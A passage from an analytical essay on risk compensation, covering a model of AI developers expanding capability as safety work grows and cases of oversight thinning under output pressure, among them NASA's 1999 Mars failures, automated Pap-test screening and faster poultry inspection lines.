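Organizations probably differ most in how free they are to change their behavior. Drivers have a lot of this freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A rule that a colleague must approve every change has a similar weakness, since the record shows the approval but not how carefully the colleague checked the change. Limits on volume, such as a workload cap, are harder to evade and leave a company little room to turn safety into output. Together, the conditions suggest that compensation would be strongest in a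 fast-growing software company with a conspicuous new tool and few binding rules, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

### Trammell's model

Trammell showed with a small model that rational compensation can more than offset a safety gain, although many people assume it can offset only part of one. His example is an AI developer whose system either works safely or causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The same mathematics would apply to anyone who risks a bad outcome for a benefit that grows with use.

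The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is or how widely people use it. Others have already done an amount S of safety work. The probability that nothing goes wrong is

*survival = exp(−C/S)*

With no use at all, survival is certain. More use lowers it and more safety work raises it. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

If things go well, the developer receives C + k. Trammell measures C so that each unit adds one unit of benefit. The constant k is the value of doing without the technology, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. If k is positive, a world without AI is better than a catastrophe, which he takes to be the usual view. The developer then maximizes

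*expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)*

A small increase in C raises the payoff from success by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success by a proportion of 1/S. It is worth making as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The developer stops where they are equal:

*1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k*

If S is smaller than k, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using, and C is zero. Otherwise, putting the best choice back into the survival formula gives

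*survival = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))*

With k = 0, this is exp(−1), or about 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. When safety work doubles, the developer doubles use, so compensation is exactly 100 percent.

With k = 1, safety work backfires. At S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 61 percent. Doubling S to 4 would raise survival to 78 percent if C stayed at 1, but the developer's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers survival to 47 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 percent instead of falling to 22 percent, so compensation is about 178 percent. The developer still benefits from raising C, because its expected payoff increases from 1.21 to 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it had kept C at 1.

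More safety work backfires because a developer with something to lose holds back more to begin with. At S = 2, it uses only half as much of the technology as a developer with k = 0 would. When S doubles, it wants to double the sum C + k from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C has to triple, from 1 to 3. More safety work would increase survival only if k were negative, meaning that the developer preferred catastrophe to a world without AI.

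Safety work lets a developer have more capability for the same risk. The developer may respond by increasing capability so much that it ends up less safe. This depends on safety work helping most at high levels of use. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, work that makes an already planned system safer without also making a much more dangerous one attractive.

A developer can fare much worse if it overestimates how much safety work exists. If it believes there is twice as much as there really is, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 0, the chance of survival falls from 37 to 14 percent and again stays there regardless of S. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 22 to 17 percent. One reader of the post therefore suggested that it would be worth telling people whenever a safety measure achieves less than they think, and Trammell agreed.

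The model leaves out the possibility that a developer does less safety work of its own when outsiders do more, which matters for review. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, a term he uses only for increases in capability or use. The reviewers who skim because they have an automated checker are an example of crowding out in his terms, but they also fit the broader definition of risk compensation because their behavior gets riskier in response to protection.

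### A ceiling on use

So far the developer could always gain by raising C. Now suppose that C cannot exceed 1, perhaps because more use would bring no further benefit or because a regulator forbids it. With k = 0, the developer would choose C = 2 when S is 2 and C = 4 when S is 4, but the limit keeps C at 1 in both cases. Doubling the safety work then raises survival from 61 to 78 percent, and none of the gain is lost to a higher C.

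The table gives the probability of survival for a range of values.

| Safety work (S) | k = 0, no ceiling | k = 1, no ceiling | k = 0, C at most 1 | k = 1, C at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 72% | 51% | 72% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 78% | 78% |
| 10 | 37% | 41% | 90% | 90% |

Survival, shown in the last column, falls and then rises. At first the technology is so dangerous that nobody uses it and nobody gets hurt. Some safety work makes it worth using, and survival drops. Once use reaches the ceiling, further safety work can only raise survival. Trammell sees this pattern in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, more safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little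 to gain from reckless flying beyond slightly cheaper tickets.

Trammell doubts that real ceilings are this abrupt. Benefits usually tail off gradually, so even a very safe activity leaves some room for compensation. Making aircraft 1 percent safer might make pilots slightly more careless, though by less than 1 percent.

A ceiling also protects only against the behavior it limits. If the software team may release no more than 40 changes a week, it cannot use its automated checker to release more, but its reviewers can still read each change less carefully. To keep the whole gain from the checker, the team would need to hold both the number of changes and the care per change constant.

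The model also implies that people can respond to added safety by taking more risk only if the danger had been holding them back. A company whose customers bear the harm from its errors may already release everything it can, with as little checking as it can get away with. Almost all of a better checker's benefit would then go to reducing errors, because the company had no caution left to give up. A careful company could lose more of the benefit to compensation and still have far fewer errors overall, so a high rate of compensation does not prove that a company is reckless.

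### Are AI developers holding back?

Trammell's model predicts strong compensation only if AI developers stop well short of what they would do if there were no danger. A reader of Trammell's post did not think such "meaningful restraint" existed, and thought it might never exist. If developers are already moving as fast as they would without any danger, safety work will not lead them to go faster, so it reduces risk without being offset.

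The reader considered a future in which developers hold back because they are worried about the risks, and earlier safety work weakens their restraint by making them less worried. Even then, much current safety research might help by giving developers a shared understanding of the risks. The greatest danger could come from the one developer who underestimates those risks and continues when the others stop.

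Trammell largely agreed that the objection held at the time. He replied that there was not "a ton of restraint", so compensation was probably weak, and he edited the post's introduction to say he did not know whether the effect was large for AI. But he saw a good chance that this would change. A developer may one day be able to build a system that would bring enormous benefits if it worked and disaster if it did not. The developer would then have a strong reason to wait, which a new safety method could remove.

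Trammell also gave a possible example from existing systems, though he did not measure the effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, makes AI more reliable. This may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. A developer with rivals may respond differently from the single developer in his model.

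The disagreement is partly about checkable facts. If developers are holding back, there should be models they have delayed, restricted or left unreleased because of a specific danger. They would then be compensating if a new safeguard led them to lift the restriction or build something more dangerous. If they would have released the same models on the same dates without the safeguard, the reader is right, and extra risk-taking does not offset the safeguard's benefit.

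## Why organizations turn spare capacity into output

Trammell models an AI developer as a single decision-maker who weighs a benefit against a danger. But in a company, a manager may promise a customer an earlier date, and a reviewer may read faster to keep up. Together they turn a productivity gain into output, although neither has weighed the risk. Safety researchers have studied this kind of process for decades, mostly by working backward from accidents.

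### How work drifts toward an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organization's work as a point moving within three boundaries. The organization goes broke if the work crosses the first, and staff have more work than they can handle if it crosses the second. If it crosses the third, people lose control of the process and may cause an accident. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes tend to move it toward the accident boundary.

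One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people in and around the shipping company had let too many passengers aboard, tolerated overloaded trucks, put crews under time pressure and moved the ship to a port where it had to dock differently. Each was trying to save time or money in their own area, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

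Backup protection makes the drift harder to notice. If a plant has several independent defenses, nothing visible happens when one lapses, so Rasmussen expected defenses to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Similarly, on a software team with human reviewers and an automated checker, a reviewer who starts to skim will see few consequences as long as the tool catches most of what the reviewer misses.

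Rasmussen also cited the Munich taxi trial. He thought drivers stay close to the point where they would lose control, guided by how the car responds, whereas Wilde thought they aim for a fixed level of risk. Rasmussen therefore expected people to use up wider safety margins, so he preferred to show them where the boundary is. He thought safety campaigns can push back against the pressure, but only for as long as they continue.

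### New capacity and a faster pace

David Woods and other safety researchers use the term "law of stretched systems" for the tendency to turn any improvement into a higher tempo of work. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) credits the law to Larry Hirschhorn, who stated it as "every system always operates at its capacity."

In one reported case, a hospital had filled all its beds. A patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One patient in recovery was waiting for an intensive care bed, the patient in that bed was waiting for a ward bed, and the patient in the ward bed was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Empty beds, which may look wasteful, had previously kept a relative's late arrival from delaying surgery.

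This is better read as a tendency than as a law, since the Korean workers who apparently took their saved time as leisure were not operating at capacity. It also doesn't specify how much of a gain goes to a faster pace of work.

Erik Hollnagel described the same pressure from the worker's side, as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People can rarely be both quick and thorough, so they use rules of thumb, such as assuming that a colleague will check something later. People keep using these rules because they usually work. The rules fail when two people each rely on the other to be thorough. A programmer may skip a test because she expects a reviewer to read the change, while the reviewer approves it quickly because he assumes she tested it.

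The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organization can come to accept such departures officially. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked through a seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. The flights continued, and each safe return made the next decision easier to justify. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the review procedures, but their idea of acceptable damage had shifted.

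Cook and Rasmussen similarly expect that in hospitals, long periods without an accident let the accepted limit move outward gradually, and that a publicized accident moves it back in one step.

### Why checking loses to output

Repenning and Sterman (2001) give the most explicit account of the feedback in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They conducted more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In their model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, the amount of usable work done per hour. Capability decays unless people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. This improvement work is broader than oversight, but it competes with production for hours in the same way.

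Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and can produce one unit of work per hour. Without improvement work, that capability would fall by 5 percent a quarter. Each weekly hour of improvement adds 0.005 units per quarter, so the team keeps its capability steady by spending 10 hours a week on improvement. With these invented numbers, weekly output changes as follows.

| Weekly hours on improvement | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 |
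|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 86 | 70 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 84 | 91 | 104 |

If the team stops improvement work, its total output stays higher until the sixth quarter than it would have been otherwise. A manager who cut improvement time and changed jobs after a year would leave with an excellent record. The successor would see output falling and might well demand more hours of production, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

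Managers also learn the wrong lesson from pressing workers to produce more. In one of the paper's illustrations, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees only the six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking three times as much as they were. The damage appears months later, when nobody connects it to the pressure. An engineer at a car company complained, in the remark that became the paper's title, that preventing a problem earns no credit.

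An output target makes this worse, because it turns a general wish for more into a number that people must reach by a date. A supervisor at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that team leaders had to hit their "pack counts," so even when a fifth of the output was garbage, they would not stop the line to fix the cause. At another firm, the general manager wanted a new development process to raise throughput by 50 percent in two years. The company launched many new projects in anticipation, which left its engineers no time to learn the tools that were supposed to produce the gain. A target to double pull requests has the same weakness, because it counts merged changes but not the errors that reviewers prevent.

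### NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper"

In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, started a program called "Faster, Better, Cheaper" with the explicit goal of flying more missions and making them quicker and less expensive. According to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001), he moved work to private industry and minimized government oversight.

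The savings were large. The asteroid probe NEAR cost about $122 million, while NASA (2023) puts development costs at $479 million for the earlier Mars Observer and almost $1.4 billion for the Saturn mission Cassini. In *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, Ward (2010) draws on a book by Howard McCurdy and counts 16 missions that together cost less than Cassini.

Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, but in 1999 four out of five failed: the Wide Field Infrared Explorer, a space telescope; Mars Climate Orbiter; Mars Polar Lander; and Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that traveled with the lander. The other two of the six failures were the satellite Lewis, lost in 1997, and Clark, which never flew. Breaking Defense reports that NASA canceled Clark when its projected cost growth headed toward 23 percent, above the agency's 15 percent limit.

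Goldin defended NASA's record at a March 2000 hearing, published in the U.S. Senate's *NASA Management Problems* (2003). He said that the agency had saved nearly $40 billion from planned budgets, which covered far more than these 16 missions, and had lost less than 3 percent of its payloads since 1992. That percentage was by value, and by number NASA had lost 10 of 146, or almost 7 percent.

Goldin had commissioned an inquiry, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which compared three successful missions with three of the 1999 failures. It found that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA center that ran them, had gone from one to four flight projects at a time to 10 to 15 within three years. The laboratory did not have enough experienced managers for that many projects.

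The orbiter and the lander belonged to one project, Mars '98. Pathfinder, an earlier and successful rover mission, had cost about $200 million to develop. Mars '98 cost about $190 million for two spacecraft with roughly three times as much science, and the inquiry judged it underfunded by at least 30 percent. NASA had fixed the launch date, the rocket, the scientific goals and the budget, so once the safety margins were gone, only the level of risk could still change.

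The errors were simple. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data for the orbiter in English instead of metric units. An understaffed navigation team noticed anomalies during the flight but did not pursue them far enough to find the cause. The lander most likely shut off its engines too early because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown. A system test could have exposed this, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The inquiry concluded that the orbiter had lacked adequate oversight, testing and independent analysis, which normally catch such mistakes.

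The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) found that some projects had overemphasized cost and schedule. NASA had also replaced "oversight" of contractors with "insight" and spent far less on monitoring them.

It is harder to say whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk. Managers at the laboratory believed headquarters would not allow any cost increase, so they advocated for the project instead of pressing their concerns. Headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was feasible. According to Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001), NASA's inspector general later found no written policy for the program, and project managers had different ideas of what counted as a prudent risk. The pressure did not all come from Congress. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, the House science committee pointed out that Congress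 had given NASA more money than the agency requested in four of the previous six years.

The inquiry's comparison suggests that cheap missions could work if they kept some slack. Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor had adequate margins. Deep Space 1 did not, but it succeeded after NASA reduced its goals and delayed its launch by several months. However, the comparison covered only six missions, and the reviewers knew which had failed before they judged the margins. A study of 31 low-cost NASA projects from 1992 to 2008, described by strategy+business, also found early success followed by failures, and warned against stretching people and projects too thin.

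Ward argues that NASA should have counted successes per dollar. By that measure the program did very well, with ten successes for less than the price of one traditional mission. This is a strong defense for robotic probes, where a failure mostly loses money and data. It would not justify the same failure rate where mistakes kill people, and Ward concedes that tolerance for failure is lower on crewed flights. It also doesn't show that thinner checking was necessary for the savings, since Pathfinder was both cheap and well tested.

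After the inquiry, NASA set up a reserve fund for unexpected costs and delayed one of two planned Mars missions by at least two years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported. This fits Cook and Rasmussen's expectation that a publicized failure moves the accepted limit back.

### Organizations that keep checking under pressure

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley began to study what it called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. The group found that aircraft carrier crews organized themselves differently when the tempo rose. According to Rasmussen's summary of the work, crew members' duties then overlapped a great deal, so they could catch each other's errors. Organizations under pressure for output therefore don't have to give up checking.

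Cook and Rasmussen think that such organizations have an accurate, shared picture of how close they are to the limit, and keep the limit fairly fixed. They also note that regulators usually watch these organizations closely, as in US commercial aviation and nuclear power. It is therefore unclear how much of the caution would survive without outside control. The Berkeley group also chose successful organizations, so its work shows that sustained checking is possible, but not how common it is. An aircraft carrier also doesn't risk losing customers to a competitor that does fewer checks.

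Some ordinary companies have also managed to invest in prevention. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, put more work into planned maintenance in the mid-1990s, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Managers persisted because they had played a simulation game in which costs rose before they fell. Pump failures dropped from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and the refinery set 34 production records. Du Pont, where the game originated, had similar success, but company-wide job cuts then weakened the program. Repenning and Sterman found that successful companies often set aside the resources they had freed for further improvement, but that such companies were the exception.

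Organizations may need better checking before they can grow. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a paper on air traffic control, argues that if heavier traffic would endanger flights, safety must improve before controllers can handle more of them. But an airport may then use its safety gain to handle more traffic, much as the law of stretched systems predicts.

### Can drift be predicted?

Drift models are much better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. Rasmussen observed that because people never follow rules to the letter, investigators can always find somebody who broke one before an accident. His own theory is open to the same objection, because investigators can nearly always find an earlier loosening of standards, and nobody investigates the organizations that loosened theirs just as much without an accident. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that only accidents reveal unambiguously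 where the boundary lies, and that there has been little research on measuring where an organization is relative to it.

A fairer test would measure checking before anything goes wrong. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write code at a group of software companies that are under strong pressure for output, have no rule protecting review time and have had no recent scandal. If drift models are right, review time per change will fall, even among changes of similar risk, and it will fall further where managers set output targets. If review time held steady or rose at most of these companies for two years, that would be strong evidence against the models.

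A fall would be weaker evidence for them, because a company might deliberately shift hours from review to writing once writing becomes more productive. With drift, by contrast, review should keep getting thinner after the tool and the workload have stabilized, without anyone deciding that it should, and then recover abruptly after a publicized failure.

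## Automated inspection in cervical screening and slaughterhouses

In cervical screening, technicians examine cells from a Pap test under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. US law requires them to keep a daily count of their slides, and a colleague can re-examine any slide to see what they missed. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how checking changes with speed, without waiting for an accident. Many laboratories have also had automated help for two decades, so there is some evidence of what they did with the time it saved.

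### How the imagers work

Without an imager, a technician has to search the whole slide. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which reached US laboratories in 2003, and its later competitor FocalPoint scan each slide first and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. ThinPrep selects 22 fields, and FocalPoint selects 10. A motorized microscope then shows the technician each field in turn. If every field looks normal, the technician can report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. If any field looks abnormal, the technician has to examine the entire slide, which laboratories call a full manual review.

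The time the imager saves therefore depends partly on the technician's judgment. A technician in a hurry can avoid a full manual review by deciding that a doubtful cell is normal.

The first imager improved accuracy modestly. In the approval trial described in *Imaging System*, Cytyc's label for its ThinPrep product, technicians caught 82 percent of slides with borderline or worse changes using the imager, compared with 76 percent by hand. They were not significantly better at catching the more serious changes. Imaging Technology News reported that a later Australian study of 55,164 women did find more of these with the imager, an extra 1.3 high-grade cases per 1,000 women.

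The effect on speed was much larger. Technicians in the approval trial typically doubled their daily output, according to *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010).

### How many slides a technician may examine

The US limit on slides began with a 1987 Wall Street Journal report on women harmed by Pap tests that laboratories had wrongly called normal. Some of the technicians were examining about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law the next year, and regulators then set a maximum of 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, recalled that no robust data supported that number, but that the field clearly needed a limit.

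When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, it allowed a technician to screen up to 200 slides a day with it. FocalPoint's limit was originally 170 (Faison, 2012). Both limits came from the manufacturers' trials, in which no technician had kept up such a pace for a full day. The highest average, 230 slides a day, came from a technician who had screened for little more than four hours a day, and the manufacturer had scaled the result up to eight hours.

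In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who led a professional task force on the subject, calculated how much time a technician would have to look at cells under the limit of 200 slides a day. That pace allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide takes 48 seconds and the computer records take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for all 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the technician has 197 seconds for the fields. Because the other tasks take a fixed time, doubling the number of slides cuts the time spent looking at cells on each slide by almost three quarters.

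Laboratories disagreed about how to count slides under the new limits, so in 2010 the FDA published a rule. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the selected fields, as one if the technician examines the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if the technician does both. The total may not exceed 100. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, translated these values into 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes of an eight-hour day. If every slide goes through the imager, the rule reduces to

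*counted slides = slides examined × (0.5 + share given full manual review)*

A technician who fully reviews a fifth of the slides can therefore legally examine about 143 a day. Elsheikh's task force thought this was too many, and in 2011 it advised laboratories to average no more than 70 counted slides per technician a day, or 100 actual slides in this example. Four professional societies endorsed its recommendations.

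As a side effect of the counting rule, a technician who does fewer full reviews gets a lower count and may take on more slides. The task force also recommended that technicians fully review at least 15 percent of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher.

### What happened when technicians sped up

The task force relied heavily on two studies that asked technicians to work faster. In the first, Elsheikh and colleagues followed three technicians at an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks. The technicians worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each technician to aim for about 15 percent more slides than in the second phase. They called this an expectation, not a quota, and did not suggest how to meet it. Other technicians rescreened every slide.

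Levi and colleagues repeated the design over six weeks with three technicians and the FocalPoint imager. The table compares the first and last phases. The number of counted slides comes from the FDA's formula.

| Study and phase | Slides per day | Counted slides | Minutes per slide | Full manual review | Abnormal findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, usual pace | 87 | 66 | 5.0 | 25% | 10.4% |
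| ThinPrep, sped up | 118 | 83 | 3.7 | 20% | 8.3% |
| FocalPoint, usual pace | 77 | 67 | 5.5 | 38% | 15.5% |
| FocalPoint, sped up | 114 | 79 | 3.7 | 19% | 10.5% |

Technicians found fewer abnormal slides in both studies, even though they stayed well within the legal limit of 100 counted slides. In the FocalPoint study, they examined 49 percent more slides, but their counted workload rose by only 17 percent because they did half as many full reviews per slide. An inspector checking only the counted workload would have missed most of the speed-up.

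In interviews afterward, the three technicians told Elsheikh and colleagues that they had set themselves a quota anyway. Two used a timer to keep pace. The technicians stopped glancing outside the 22 fields, though their laboratory normally encouraged it, and they ignored subtle signs that would usually have led them to examine the whole slide. They no longer showed difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and did not believe they could work this way routinely.

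Some of the time the technicians saved went to neither output nor checking. By the last phase they were running out of slides before their shift ended, and their screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day. They could have spent longer on each slide and still finished the day's work.

The fastest of the three technicians found 27 percent fewer abnormal slides in the last phase than in the first, while the slowest found only 6 percent fewer. In the middle phase, at 87 slides a day, the slowest found more than in the first. The individual technicians' counts give a rate of 8.6 percent abnormal findings in the last phase, not the reported 8.3, so the overall drop may have been slightly smaller than reported.

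The harm that the missed findings would have done is less clear. Most were borderline changes, which fell from 6.7 to 4.9 percent of slides. The share of borderline cases that tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancer, rose from 48 to 59 percent. Elsheikh takes this as a sign that the technicians had raised their threshold and were missing real abnormalities. But the same percentages imply that borderline cases positive for these types fell only from about 3.2 to 2.9 percent of all slides. Most of the borderline findings that disappeared would therefore have tested negative for these types and were probably less important.

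Two other results from the study are more worrying but less certain, since either change could be due to chance. The share of abnormal slides that the technicians missed and their colleagues caught rose from 3.8 percent (11 slides) in the first phase to 7.0 percent (21 slides) in the last. High-grade findings fell from 0.9 to 0.7 percent of slides.

A separate comparison by Andrew Renshaw, which Elsheikh summarizes, looked at how the imager's benefit depends on pace. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, technicians with the imager consistently detected more high-grade or worse cases than technicians without it, but above 103 they did not. In risk compensation terms, technicians at the highest pace had offset the whole accuracy gain for these cases.

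### Whether laboratories work at that pace

The two speed-up studies covered only six technicians, and the researchers imposed the faster pace. With more time, or with feedback on their mistakes, the technicians might have adapted. Elsheikh replies that the technicians were good performers, that two laboratories with different imagers got similar results, and that there is no published evidence of technicians adapting to such speeds. The ThinPrep technicians also didn't have to do the clerical checks that normally take about a minute per slide, so the same pace would be harder to keep up in ordinary work.

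These studies show that working faster can cancel out the accuracy gain, but they don't show that this usually happens in laboratories. A 2010 survey of 31 laboratories with 312 technicians suggests that most did not push their staff to the legal maximum. All of the hospital laboratories averaged 80 slides a day or fewer per technician, and 88 percent of the others averaged 120 or fewer. In an older survey, *How Many Slides?*, Thompson and Mason found an average of 55 slides a day among 244 practitioners.

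But the 2010 survey is less reassuring when compared with the reading speed at which accuracy fell. Forty-two percent of the non-hospital laboratories averaged more than 100 slides a day, and a quarter did full manual reviews on fewer than 15 percent of slides. Large commercial laboratories, which probably had the strongest reasons to speed up, hardly took part. Elsheikh and colleagues also cite an Irish laboratory where technicians fully reviewed only 3 percent of slides. Some laboratories were probably giving up part of the imager's benefit, though nobody has measured how many.

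The FDA warned in 2010 that laboratories should never treat the maximum as a performance target. Birdsong reported in 2012 that all the major professional societies in the field considered the upper end of the permitted range unsafe. He added that errors were becoming more serious because women were being screened less often, so a missed abnormality would go unnoticed for longer.

In 2016 Gutierrez, of the FDA, outlined a different approach based on a timing study of 102 technicians. The imager would measure how long each technician takes for each kind of review and calculate a personal workload limit, updated every few weeks. This would suit people who work at different speeds. But a technician who began to rush would also get a higher limit, unless the FDA restricted how far the personal limits could move, which Gutierrez suggested it might.

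### Newer AI systems

The Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA cleared in 2024, replaces the microscope with a screen. It photographs the whole slide, and an AI model picks out 30 images of cells or cell clusters, arranged by the diagnosis they might support. The technician must look at all 30 and can call up more images or move around the full slide.

The regulator again responded to faster inspection by raising the daily limit. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, each case counts as half a slide, so a technician may review 200 cases a day. Hologic, the manufacturer, advertises more "workload potential" from the half-slide count on its marketing page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*.

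The system seems better than the older imager at finding serious disease. In the FDA's summary of the clinical study, reviewers using it caught 81.5 percent of high-grade or worse cases, compared with 77.9 percent with ThinPrep, but they also raised more false alarms.

Hologic also timed 12 of the technicians. Their median times per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones were about as good at finding abnormal cases as the slower ones. Hologic compared different people working at paces they had chosen themselves, so this result does not contradict the speed-up studies. The speed a skilled technician finds comfortable is weak evidence of how well a slower colleague would do if a manager asked them to match it.

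Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, had two pairs of reviewers, each made up of a technician and a pathologist, examine the same 1,500 cases with both the ThinPrep and Genius systems. Average review time was 138 seconds with ThinPrep and 70 with Genius. Reviewers agreed with the original diagnosis on 76 percent of abnormal cases with ThinPrep and 85 percent with Genius, a difference that was not statistically significant. On negative cases, agreement was 96 percent with ThinPrep and 92 percent with Genius.

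Part of the time saved went to more checking. Technicians sent 247 cases to a pathologist when they used Genius and 153 when they used ThinPrep. Even so, the total review time for all the cases fell from 56 hours to 28.5.

The same Dallas laboratory later reported on its routine work. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 months before the laboratory adopted Genius with eight months after. Technicians as a group reviewed about 750 cases a day in both periods, but the average number working each day fell from 10.4 to 8.1. Each reviewed 95 cases a day, up from 75. Negative results reached patients after 65 hours instead of 79.

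The gain mostly meant that the laboratory needed fewer people and delivered results sooner. Its output did not rise, which fits the rebound theory if demand responds little to cost. A faster laboratory doesn't lead women to have more Pap tests, although a cheap and quick one could take business from its competitors.

Human time per case fell, yet the laboratory reported more disease. Negative results dropped from 93.8 to 91.8 percent of cases, and every abnormal category grew. The opposite happened when technicians sped up with the older imagers. These results suggest that a good enough tool can let people look for less time without missing more, and that minutes per case are a poor measure of oversight when the tool changes.

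Weatherhead and colleagues did not check the diagnoses against biopsies, so some of the additional findings may be false alarms. Reviewers in both earlier comparisons had called more normal cases abnormal when using Genius. Hologic employed one of the paper's authors and two of the 2025 comparison's authors.

The laboratory sent its pathologists 145 cases a day, up from 106, while the average number of pathologists working each day fell from 4.4 to 3.4. Each therefore handled almost twice as many cases. More cases got a second look from a pathologist, but the pathologists had less time for each one unless they worked longer hours or dropped other tasks.

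The laboratory still had unused capacity under the law, because technicians' 95 daily cases would count as fewer than 50 slides if they reviewed them all with Genius. Nobody appears to have repeated the speed-up experiment with an AI system, so we don't know how fast technicians could work before the new accuracy gain disappeared.

### Faster lines in poultry plants

In US slaughterhouses, the gain came mainly from reorganizing inspection rather than automating it. The law requires a government inspector to examine every bird carcass. Under the older systems, inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, stood along the line, looked for defects and told company employees what to trim or discard. In 1997, FSIS began a pilot in which company employees sorted the carcasses themselves. In 2014, it offered a version of this to all chicken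 and turkey plants as the New Poultry Inspection System.

Company employees now remove bad carcasses and trim the others before a government inspector sees them at the end of the line. FSIS argues that one inspector can work much faster because most of the remaining birds are acceptable. The fastest older system for chickens allowed 140 birds a minute with four inspectors, giving each about 1.7 seconds per bird. A single inspector has 0.43 seconds per bird at 140 birds a minute and 0.34 seconds at 175.

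The time government inspectors spend on each bird on the line has therefore fallen by at least three quarters. Total oversight may have fallen much less, because company employees do more of it. But these employees, unlike government inspectors, work for the business that profits from a faster line.

FSIS first proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute for the new system, then settled on 140 after public comments. It gave waivers to the 20 chicken plants from the pilot. In 2017 the National Chicken Council, an industry group, asked the agency to let plants run at any speed at which they could control contamination. FSIS refused, but in 2018 it began offering more plants waivers to run at up to 175 birds a minute.

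The main food-safety evidence comes from an FSIS-commissioned study of 97 chicken plants in 2018 and 2019. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) reports that plants with waivers did not have significantly more *Salmonella* on their carcasses or significantly more food-safety violations than slower plants.

The *Salmonella* result is more convincing than the one for violations, because a laboratory test doesn't depend on how long an inspector looked at the bird. Many violations are counted only if an inspector notices them, and inspectors might notice fewer on a faster line.

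A larger weakness of the comparison is that FSIS chose which plants could go faster. To get a waiver under the 2018 criteria, a plant needed a good *Salmonella* record, a year of compliance with the new system and no recent enforcement action. It also had to test for *Salmonella* at least weekly and share the results, and it could lose the waiver if it fell short of these requirements. The data are good evidence that well-run, closely monitored plants can run faster without more contamination, but much weaker evidence about an average plant or about what would happen if FSIS dropped the conditions.

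Not all plants with waivers used the extra speed either. Several ran at between 140 and 160 birds a minute, taking into account their equipment, the size and condition of the birds, and how many trained employees they had to sort carcasses. A shortage of people to check carcasses could therefore limit output, at least where plants treated sorting as necessary.

### Worker safety and the 2026 proposals

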